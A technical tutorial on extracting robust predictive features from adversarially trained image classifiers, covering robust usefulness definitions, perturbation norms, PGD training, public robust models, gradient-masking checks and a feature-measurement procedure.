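# Extracting robust predictive features from adversarially trained models

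## What a robust feature is and why adversarial training selects for it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers that each use weights to turn one list of numbers (activations) into the next. Training adjusts these weights using labelled examples. A network can be highly accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has deliberately altered by amounts a person would not notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered pictures from the start.

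A network that keeps its predictions under adversarial changes to its input needs signals that those changes cannot easily destroy, called robust features. These features are also useful outside security because one can extract them from the trained network, test them individually, work out what they represent, and reuse them in a simpler predictor or on a new dataset.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues introduced most of the vocabulary for this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They trained a network in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 95.25% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0.0% under attack. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 90.83% on unaltered pictures and 70.90% under attack.

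### Perturbation sets and norms

The perturbation set Δ is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input. It usually contains every change δ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most some radius ε. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry of δ.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. With an L2 radius of 0.5, as in the experiment above, an adversary can change one of those numbers by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009 each, which is a little over two steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. With an L∞ radius of 8/255, the adversary can change all 3,072 numbers by eight steps each. Attacks can't try every δ in such a set, so they search it. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that raises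 the model's error fastest and pulls the result back into the set after each step.

### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Ilyas and colleagues work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into one number; "how furry the animal looks" would do, if someone could compute it. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one until its mean over the data is zero and its variance is one. The usefulness of f is then

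ρ = E[y · f(x)],

the average of label times feature. When the two classes are equally common, this is the ordinary correlation between the feature and the label. A negative value is no loss, since −f is then a useful feature.

Robust usefulness puts an adversary inside the average:

γ = E[ worst case over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ].

For each input, the adversary picks the allowed change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label, and γ is the average agreement that remains. A robust feature has γ above zero. A useful non-robust feature has ρ clearly above zero but γ below zero, so allowed changes are enough to reverse its correlation with the label.

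In a network, these definitions apply most naturally to the penultimate layer, the last activations before the output. The output step is a linear function of these activations. The network multiplies each one by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. If there are two classes, the sign of this sum gives the label. With more classes, the network computes one such sum per class and chooses the class with the largest. Each activation in the penultimate layer is therefore a feature in the sense above, and together these activations are the features the classifier uses.

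### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an input consists of two independent numbers. Coordinate A has mean 3y and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3. Coordinate B has mean 0.3y and noise with standard deviation 0.1. A has the larger signal, but B is more precise. The adversary may move each coordinate by up to 0.5 (an L∞ radius of 0.5).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness ρ | 0.71 | 0.95 |
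| Robust usefulness γ | 0.59 | −0.63 |
| Accuracy alone, unaltered | 84% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy alone, attacked | 80% | 2% |

The usefulness of A is its mean divided by its overall spread, 3/√18, and that of B is 0.3/√0.1. To get the values under attack, we first subtract 0.5 from each mean. A's mean falls only from 3 to 2.5, but B's falls from 0.3 to −0.2. B's small spread made it useful before the attack, but now it means that nearly every positive example looks like a negative one.

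*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives the general formula for linear features. Let f(x) be a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weight vector a, divided by the sum's standard deviation. Its robust usefulness equals its usefulness minus a penalty of ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖Σ, where ‖a‖Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum and ‖a‖\* is the dual norm, which measures how much a unit perturbation can change that sum. For a single coordinate, the penalty is ε divided by the coordinate's standard deviation. This penalty is 0.12 for A and 1.58 for B.

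### What each kind of training rewards

Standard training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that the adversary can cause:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes adversarial training as two alternating steps. An attack finds a perturbation δ that gives a high loss under the current weights, and the training algorithm then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input.

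The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, minus the average of y times the weighted sum of features, shows the effect on A and B most clearly. For standardised A and B with positive weights, the standard loss is −(0.71·w_A + 0.95·w_B), so a unit of weight on B lowers it more than a unit on A. The adversarial loss is −0.59·w_A + 0.63·w_B, so any positive weight on B raises it. A negative weight does not help either, because the adversary would push B the other way, so the best weight for B is zero.

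The conclusion also holds when the goal is to make as few errors as possible, rather than to minimize that toy loss. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives the best linear classifier for two Gaussian classes, with and without an L∞ adversary. When the coordinates are independent, the robust classifier's weight on each coordinate is the coordinate's mean, moved towards zero by the radius but not past it, then divided by the noise variance. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) has the same shrinking rule, called soft-thresholding, for equal noise in all coordinates. Applying the rule to the raw coordinates of the example changes the weights on A and B from 0.33 and 30 to 0.28 and 0. The standard classifier gets 99.9% of unaltered inputs right and about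 5% of attacked ones, while the robust classifier gets 84% and 80%.

So robustness greatly reduces ordinary accuracy here, but only because the radius exceeds B's mean. At a radius of 0.1, the best robust classifier still uses B, with a weight of 20, and loses less than 0.01 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is typical of their setting, where the accuracy gap for small radii grows at most with the square of ε.

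B is unusual in being so predictive on its own. Tsipras and colleagues built a version in which each fragile signal is almost worthless individually. One coordinate agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others each lean towards the label by a tiny amount η. A standard classifier averages the weak coordinates because doing so gives over 99% accuracy. An L∞ adversary with radius 2η can reverse the lean of every weak coordinate at once. They proved that on this data, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack, even with unlimited training data. Adversarial training of a linear classifier puts the weight on the one strong coordinate and reaches 95% accuracy both with and without the attack.

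These are linear models, which can only reweight the features they receive, whereas a network also builds its own. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs consist of patches. A few patches carry a strong, robust signal for the class, and many more carry a weak, non-robust one. Standard training provably learns mainly the weak signals because there are so many, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. The proof depends heavily on this assumption about the data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adopts the same mix of strong robust and dense weak features in its synthetic data to study superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

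Real data contain useful weak signals of this sort. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on medical images in which only non-robust features still matched the labels. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, such a network reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on the ordinary test images, where guessing would give 11%. A network that could use all the features reached 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%, so dropping the non-robust features lowered accuracy by about 12 points on this set. A feature that helps on average can still hurt on particular inputs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones.

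### The Gaussian analysis: robust training as a prior

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case that shows how the learned parameters change as the radius grows. Two classes form Gaussian clouds centred at μ\* and −μ\*, with the same covariance matrix Σ\*, which records how wide the clouds are in each direction. The learner estimates a mean μ and a covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that make the data most probable. It then labels an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Because Σ is inverted, directions with little noise, like B, get large weights. In the robust version, an adversary moves each sample by up to ε in the L2 norm to make it as improbable as possible, and the learner picks the μ and Σ that maximise the likelihood under these worst-case moves.

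The estimate of the mean does not change. The covariance becomes

Σ_r = ½Σ\* + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ\* + ¼Σ\*² ),

where I is the identity matrix, the covariance of a cloud that is equally wide in every direction, and λ falls as ε grows. With no adversary, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns Σ\*. As the radius increases, the identity takes up a larger share.

The variances of A and B are 9 and 0.01. Setting 1/λ to 0.01, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.06, gives learned variances of 9.02 and 0.026. A's variance barely changes, but B's more than doubles, so the weight on B falls from 30 to about 11 while the weight on A stays at 0.33. If the identity term completely dominated the learned covariance, the weights would be proportional to the means, 3 and 0.3, and the classifier's weight vector would point from one class centre to the other. A related theorem in the same analysis shows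 that, in the worst case over possible means, the gradient of the robust classifier lies closer to the line between the centres than the gradient of the standard one.

This happens because the adversary measures steps in L2 length, while the classifier measures them relative to the noise. A step of 0.5 is a sixth of a standard deviation along A and five standard deviations along B. Non-robust features are the directions in which the two measures differ greatly. Ilyas and colleagues show, for an adversary penalized at a fixed rate per unit of perturbation, that the standard solution with a given total variance is least vulnerable when the clouds are equally wide in all directions, because the two measures then agree.

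They interpret robust training as a prior, a preference that the designer fixes before seeing any data. Choosing the L2 norm discourages the learner from relying on features that are very sensitive to small L2 changes, and the radius sets how strongly. The theorem is limited to radii below some threshold and to a slightly relaxed problem in which the cap on the perturbation applies on average; that problem approaches the original one as the number of dimensions grows. Still, the idea of a prior explains why two people who train on the same pictures with different norms should expect to extract different features, which the accuracy figures alone do not explain.

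### Robust to what?

If the radius is reduced from 0.5 to 0.2, B's robust usefulness becomes 0.32, so B counts as a robust feature even though neither B nor the data has changed. Robustness is defined only relative to a perturbation set, so a list of a dataset's robust features is incomplete without a norm and a radius.

Norm-bounded changes are the usual choice, but not the only one. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations, translations and smooth deformations as alternatives, and say the right set depends on the domain. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed with critics that norm-bounded changes are a very small part of what models should withstand. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) defines robust features for corruptions such as fog and blur, by how much the corruption distorts them. The definition does not depend on whether a feature matters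 for the prediction, so a "robust feature" in that paper need not be useful.

Even when authors agree on Δ, they differ on what the adversary attacks. In the formula for γ, the adversary attacks one feature at a time. Mouton and colleagues instead use the change that most increases the whole network's loss, and call a feature robust if it remains correlated with its class under that change. This test is easier to pass, because the change that most increases the loss may not be the worst one for a given feature.

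Evidence from image backgrounds suggests that robust features need not be causal, or even about the object itself. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using pictures with objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Replacing a background typical of the class with a random one reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 network by 9.7% in relative terms, and that of a ResNet-50 trained against a strong L2 adversary by 18.9%. Nine of the ten L2 models and five of the ten L∞ models relied on backgrounds more than the standard networks did.

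Moayeri and colleagues explain their result with a linear model. If a predictor uses only the object, an L2 adversary can concentrate its whole perturbation there. If the predictor also uses the background, the adversary has to divide the perturbation between the two. An L∞ adversary can perturb every feature by the maximum amount at once, so using the background helps against it only when the background signal is larger in scale than the object signal. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found cases in which L∞ perturbations even reduce the reliance on such incidental cues. This happens when the cue matches the label only moderately often in the training data, or when it matches very often but the real signal is easier to separate. They tested this on synthetic Gaussian data, so their finding qualifies the result of Moayeri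 and colleagues but does not overturn it.

The definition of γ also makes no reference to people. Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust features should look more sensible to us, because human vision also ignores tiny pixel changes. That is reasonable to expect for a particular choice of Δ, but it has to be checked for each feature. Moayeri and colleagues made a simple counterexample by tinting CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, usually according to which half of the classes the image came from. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the test images had the tint too. The tint improved robustness even though it contained no information about the objects themselves.

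### Contaminated features

Goh raised the more technical objection that the definition of a useful non-robust feature covers two different things. Suppose we add a third coordinate, C, to the example, with mean zero in both classes and noise 0.1, so that it contains no information about the label. The feature A + 10·C has usefulness 0.69, almost the same as A alone. But the adversary can shift A by 0.5 and 10·C by 5, which lowers robust usefulness to −0.57. By the definition, this is a useful non-robust feature, much like B, whose robust usefulness is −0.63. Yet all of its predictive power comes from the robust coordinate A, while its fragility comes from C. Goh calls this cross-contamination. If all non-robust features in real networks were like this, the claim that fragile signals carry information of their own would be false.

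Engstrom and colleagues, a group that includes everyone who wrote the 2019 paper, conceded the point about the definition but denied that it affects their experiments. In the relevant experiment, they altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network classified it as the next class in a fixed order, then labelled it with that class. To a person, every picture now looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on the original, unaltered ones. If the features were contaminated, the alteration would flip only the useless part, C, and A would still indicate the old class. The new network would then learn to connect A with the wrong label and fail on the original test. Instead, it got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, the figure was 5.8%.

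The reply seems right that some non-robust features predict the label by themselves, but that does not show that contaminated features are rare, and a negative γ does not distinguish the two kinds. Goh described finding a definition that separates them as an open problem, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, still called the notion vague.

Some adversarial examples do not work through features, and Engstrom and colleagues never claimed otherwise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) examines these "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights that networks trained the same way from different random starting points do not share. The bugs are also fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the examples built not to carry over to other networks went back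 to their original label, whereas about 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the false one. Adversarial training protects against bugs as well as encouraging robust features, so high accuracy under attack does not by itself prove that a network has learned better features, since part of the gain may come from having fewer blind spots.

Contamination may be more normal in networks than Goh's construction suggests. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied two-layer networks on data made of sparse combinations of hidden patterns. They proved that standard training leaves a small "dense mixture" in each neuron, a little weight spread over a great many patterns. Ordinary inputs barely activate the mixture, but an adversary can exploit it by perturbing inputs in its direction. Adversarial training then mostly removes the mixture and leaves the rest of the neuron alone. In experiments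 on CIFAR-10, they adversarially trained a standard ResNet-34, which lowered its ordinary accuracy from over 80% to over 65% and raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to over 42%. Most neurons' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before. Some of that similarity must come from starting with already trained weights, but standard training had moved the same neurons far from their random initial weights.

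This account differs from Li and Li's, in which adversarial training shifts learning from one set of features to another. The proofs rest on different assumptions about the data, and both processes may occur in a real network. The difference matters for extracting robust features. If adversarial training mostly purifies existing features, a standard network already contains much of the robust signal, and a unit with a negative γ may be a good feature with a small non-robust component mixed in.

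## Choosing the perturbations and obtaining a robust model

The features in a robust model depend on the norm, the radius, the training attack, and the architecture. Anyone who downloads a trained model inherits all of these choices.

### The norm

L2 and L∞ perturbations remove different signals. Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture is 4/255 higher in one class and 4/255 lower in the other, like a faint tint. Cancelling the tint means changing every number by 4/255, which adds up to an L2 length of 0.87. An L∞ adversary with radius 8/255 can therefore reverse the tint, while an L2 adversary with radius 0.5 can only weaken it. Now suppose that only one number differs between the classes, and that it is 0.4 higher in one and 0.4 lower in the other. The L2 adversary can change that number by 0.5 and reverse the difference, but the L∞ adversary can change it by only 0.03.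 So a model trained against L2 perturbations can rely more on faint signals spread over a large area, and one trained against L∞ perturbations can rely more on strong local contrasts.

Training against changes measured in one norm protects only partly against changes measured in the other. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ changes. Its accuracy was 67.9% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an L∞ radius of 8/255, and 31.1% under the L2 version at radius 1.

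Changes outside the perturbation set can do even more damage. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking and library of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three L∞-robust networks correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training still helps on average across the full set of corruptions that includes this fog, so the weakness is to particular changes.

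If the likely errors are known, the norm should match them. L∞ suits inputs where each reading may be off by up to a fixed amount, and L2 suits cases where the total change matters more than how it is spread across the readings. Words and table columns need other perturbation sets.

### The radius

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, illustrate the effect of the perturbation radius ε with images that are black except for one pixel, whose value is δ in one class and zero in the other. A standard network's features can separate the classes however small δ is. A robust network has learned to ignore changes up to ε, so they expect its features to do worse once ε exceeds δ. The best radius varies between new tasks because features learned with a larger radius preserve only coarser differences.

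The same L2 radius also allows a smaller average change per value in a larger image. The usual ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3, spread evenly, changes each by about two brightness steps. The same change per value in a CIFAR-10 image would have an L2 norm of only 0.43.

Training can fail outright if the radius is too large. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that the adversarial loss hardly fell when they started from random weights. Other architectures and optimisers did not solve the problem, and neither did starting from a standard model. What worked was to start from a network already trained at a smaller radius and continue for five epochs (passes through the data) at the larger one. Their CIFAR-10 results, with a 200-step PGD attack, were:

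| Training radius | Unaltered | Attack at 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The last network is more robust at 32/255 than the others, but it gets only a third of the unaltered pictures right, and guessing would get 10%. So it can't have many useful features left.

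### One step of PGD training

Liu and Zhao (2021), in *Towards Both Accurate and Robust Neural Networks without Extra Data*, write out the usual procedure for an L∞ set. With radius ε and attack step size η, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add random noise between −ε and ε to every number.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the picture. The sign of each entry tells whether raising that number would raise the loss.
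3. Move every number by η in the direction that raises the loss: x̂ + η · sign(∇ₓL).
4. Pull back any number that is now more than ε from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat 2 to 4 for the chosen number of attack steps.
6. Compute the loss on the resulting pictures, this time with its gradient with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower it.

With ε = 8 and η = 2, a pixel with an original value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can rise to at most 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. With an L2 set, the attack instead scales the whole gradient to length η and shrinks the total perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε.

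The weight update treats the altered picture as fixed, although the attack computed it from the current weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for certain problems if the attack finds the true worst case. Nobody can guarantee that the attack does so for a deep network, but the method works well in practice.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training. Salman and colleagues used three steps of size 2ε/3. Shaeiri and colleagues set the number of steps to 2.5ε/η, which gives ten steps when the radius ε is 8/255 and the step size η is 2/255. Under both rules, the steps add up to at least 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole set of allowed perturbations.

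One-step training takes less compute but produces less robust models. In the RobustBench table, a ResNet-50 trained with a well-known one-step method has 26.24% robust accuracy on ImageNet at an L∞ radius of 4/255, compared with 34.96% for the ResNet-50 trained by Salman and colleagues. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the attack may not account for the whole gap.

Longer training does not always make a model more robust. When Wu and colleagues ran TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, the error on attacked test images started to rise after epoch 105, while the error on ordinary ones was still falling. The usual remedy is to stop training early, when accuracy on attacked held-out images is highest.

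### The architecture

Larger networks generally withstand attacks better. With the recipe of Salman and colleagues, accuracy under attacks of size 4/255 rises from 25.32% for a ResNet-18 to 38.14% for a ResNet-50 of double width. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, by Singh, Croce and Hein, develops a training scheme for newer architectures, and accuracy rises from 49.46% for their smallest ConvNeXt to 57.70% for their largest. Width also seems to matter for the features. Salman and colleagues found that widening a standard network soon stopped improving its features for new tasks, while the features of robust networks kept improving up to the greatest width tested.

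Small networks still have advantages for research because they need little compute and have fewer units to examine. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) uses public robust ResNet-18 models at L2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

### Which models are available

Those ResNet-18s belong to the collection that Salman and colleagues published, which is still the most convenient for comparing radii. It covers four ResNet designs at nine L2 radii from 0.01 to 5, along with standard versions, six other architectures at radius 3, and some L∞ models. All went through the same 90-epoch schedule from random weights, so differences between two radii of one design come mainly from the radius. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) offers the files under the permissive MIT licence. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy falls as the radius grows:

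| L2 radius | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 68.77% | 65.49% | 62.32% | 53.12% | 45.59% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 74.78% | 73.16% | 70.43% | 62.83% | 56.13% |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 77.91% | 77.64% | 76.52% | 75.51% | 69.67% | 65.20% |

RobustBench provides more than 80 of the strongest robust models, and a user can load any of them with one line of code. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from the RobustBench catalogue with standard models of the same or a similar architecture to estimate how much ordinary accuracy the robust models lose. The table gives the most robust downloadable model in each category, according to Croce and colleagues, and the average loss of accuracy across all models in the category, according to Bunzel.

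| Dataset and perturbation set | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy | Average cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 |

The accuracy losses for the CIFAR sets are rough estimates, because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one. The ImageNet estimate uses only models with the same architecture. The accuracy loss for L2 is small partly because the radius is small. By comparison, the L∞ set for CIFAR-10 includes perturbations with an L2 norm of 1.74.

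Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024, and stronger ones exist elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes AdvXL, which applies adversarial training to very large networks and web-scale image collections. AdvXL raised the ImageNet record for robust accuracy by 11.4 points against L∞ perturbations and 14.2 points against L2 perturbations. Wu and colleagues list an AdvXL model with 83.9% ordinary accuracy and 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

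A highly ranked model does not necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The models matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time. The models do far better on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were built to expose disagreement. Still, anyone who wants features that people would recognise can't rely on the ranking alone.

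Training a new model makes most sense when the data are unlike the photographs used to train public models or when the perturbation set is unusual. Otherwise, a public model saves a lot of computing and comes with test results that others have checked.

### Combining several radii

Training at a single radius requires a compromise, since a large radius discards accurate but delicate features and a small one admits fragile ones. Liu and Zhao avoided this compromise by training six networks on CIFAR-10, at L∞ radii from 3/255 to 8/255. They froze the networks, concatenated their penultimate-layer features, and trained a linear layer on top to minimize a weighted average of the losses on ordinary and attacked images. The attacks targeted the whole combined model.

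Even with all the weight on attacked pictures, the combination got 90.06% of ordinary pictures right and 54.94% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 85.15% and 54.06% for the single network trained at 8/255. In a separate test with a larger architecture and AutoAttack, the combination got 90.93% and 53.05%, compared with 85.77% and 52.08% for ordinary PGD training. Training one network on random radii from the same range raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by about four points but lowered robustness by about as much.

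Networks trained at radii below 3/255 added little, so the benefit comes from combining moderately and highly robust features, not from including a standard network. The method requires running six networks on every image. Today's best single models perform far better than these 2021 results, but the method is still useful for extraction because each feature comes from a network with a known radius, and the linear layer's weights indicate which radii contribute most.

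### Adding a small module

The robustness feature adapter of Wu and colleagues avoids retraining a large network. The version that needs less computation freezes the original network and inserts a small module between two of its later layers. The attack perturbs activations inside the network instead of pixels, which saves passes through the earlier layers. During training, the module splits the activations into a robust part and a non-robust part. A classifier on the robust part must learn to give the correct label with and without the attack. A classifier on the non-robust part must learn to give the correct label without the attack and the network's mistaken label under attack. Another loss term pulls the robust parts of ordinary and attacked activations together and pushes them away from the non-robust parts. After training, only the robust branch remains.

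This took 0.444 seconds per batch, compared with 1.862 seconds for PGD training of the full network. When the module was combined with a standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 92.8% if the attacker could see only the original network, but fell to 2.5% if the attacker could also see the module.

The 2.5% is the relevant figure for extraction, because robust usefulness assumes that the adversary attacks the feature itself. A standard network may well contain much of the robust signal, as Allen-Zhu and Li's account suggests, but this module did not isolate it. The module did better on a network that was already robust, where it raised accuracy under a fully informed attack from 67.9% to 72.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than a percentage point. So the module might improve a robust model, but it doesn't seem able to replace one.

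### Testing for gradient masking

A network can resist gradient attacks without being robust, a problem called gradient masking. For example, if its first layer rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 on the 0–255 scale, the gradient with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Yet a change of eight steps can still push nearly any pixel to a neighbouring multiple, and some combination of these changes may fool the network. Gradient masking would also distort the measurement of individual features, because fragile features look robust when the gradient attack used to test them cannot fool the model.

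A simple check is to compare one-step with many-step attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, while PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so PGD should lower accuracy at least as much. If FGSM lowers accuracy more than a 100-step PGD attack does, PGD is probably following misleading gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a suitable series of tests: FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss, and AutoAttack. It also reports a combined accuracy, which counts a picture as correct only if the network labels it correctly without any attack and under each of the first four attacks.

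Masking can stop both kinds of attack, so a model that passes the comparison should also be tested with attacks built in other ways. AutoAttack includes one that uses no gradients. A moderate gap between PGD and AutoAttack is normal. Reznik and colleagues report accuracies of 46.5% under PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack for a robust ResNet-101, and 63.9% and 62.3% for a Swin-L. These figures come from 1,000 images, so chance alone can easily shift them by a point or two. RobustBench lists the same Swin-L at 59.56%.

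Some results can only come from a flawed test. An adversary can always leave the picture unchanged, so accuracy under a worst-case attack cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. One version of the adapter had 94.5% ordinary accuracy and 98.7% under PGD when the attacker could not see the module, so that attack was far from the worst case. Shaeiri and colleagues also point out that, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an L∞ radius of 0.5, the adversary can turn every picture uniformly grey. No network should then beat guessing, yet some of theirs appeared to learn.

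Gradient masking still misleads researchers. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* traces much of the apparent robustness of spiking networks, which compute with discrete pulses, to vanishing gradients. It breaks many more of these networks by using a better gradient estimate. RobustBench tries to prevent such mistakes by generally requiring that models have non-zero gradients, make no random choices, and run no optimisation loop while predicting.

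Published figures for MeanSparse differ. This method modifies a trained robust network to reduce the effect of small variations in its activations around their mean. Bunzel gives MeanSparse networks 75.28% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, which would make them the most robust in both L∞ rankings. Croce and colleagues give 73.10% and 58.92%, and each of the six MeanSparse entries in their tables ranks below an unmodified network of the same design. They aim to list the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, so the most likely explanation is that a later attack got past the modification.

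## Reading off the features, measuring each one and fitting a predictor

A model computes its penultimate activations every time it labels a picture, so extracting them only means saving them. Most of the work lies in measuring how useful each one is, with and without an attack, and in fitting a new linear layer small enough to inspect. The whole procedure is:

1. Divide the labelled data into training, validation and test sets. Freeze the model's weights and prepare the pictures as its makers did, with the same size and pixel scaling.
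2. Run every picture through the model and save the penultimate activations. A ResNet-50 gives 2,048 numbers per picture.
3. Compute each activation's mean and standard deviation on the training set. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, using the same two numbers for validation, test and attacked pictures. If a feature correlates negatively with the label on the training set, flip its sign.
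4. Estimate ρ for each feature as the average of y · f(x) over the validation set.
5. Attack each feature separately on the validation pictures, and estimate γ as the average of y · f(x + δ).
6. Fit a linear predictor to the standardised training features.
7. Attack the finished predictor on the test set.

The saved activations for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 10 gigabytes, and fitting a predictor to them does not require running the network again.

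For more than two classes, Crawford and colleagues write the definitions with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. To measure single features, it is simpler to take one class at a time and set y to +1 for that class and −1 for everything else. However, ρ then can't exceed 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of pictures in the class. This maximum is 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 0.06 for ImageNet, so even a perfect feature for an ImageNet class would look nearly useless. Giving the class and the rest equal total weight in every average, including the mean and variance used for standardising, raises the maximum to 1.

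With thousands of features, some will also look useful by chance. With 1,000 validation pictures, the standard error of ρ is about 0.03. If all 2,048 features were useless, about ninety would still have a ρ more than two standard errors from zero. Anyone who picks the best features on the validation set should therefore measure them again on the test set.

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) measures features by accuracy instead of correlation. A feature's usefulness is the share of inputs on which its sign matches the label, and its robustness is the share on which the sign still matches after the worst allowed change to the input. This measure is easier to interpret and extends naturally to many classes, but it doesn't account for how far a feature is from changing sign. Accuracy and correlation can therefore disagree about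 a feature that is barely positive on most members of a class and strongly negative on a few.

### The exact answer for linear features

For a linear feature, Goh's formula gives γ without an attack, and the L2 case is easy to derive. Let f(x) = w·x, shifted and scaled so that its mean is zero and its variance one. A perturbation δ changes the feature by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is never lower than −‖w‖ · ‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. The perturbation δ = −ε · w/‖w‖ reaches that limit, since it has length ε and points directly against w. The adversary uses it when y = +1 and its opposite when y = −1. Either way, y · f(x) falls by exactly ε‖w‖ on every input, so

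γ = ρ − ε‖w‖.

A feature with ρ = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 0.8 is robust at a radius of 0.25, where γ is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. It is not robust at a radius of 0.75, where γ is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The feature stops being robust at a radius of ρ/‖w‖, which is 0.625 here.

For an L∞ adversary, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖. If w has four weights of 0.4, its L2 norm is 0.8 but the sum is 1.6, so γ at an L∞ radius of 0.25 is only 0.1. These calculations ignore the limits on pixel values, which can only weaken the adversary.

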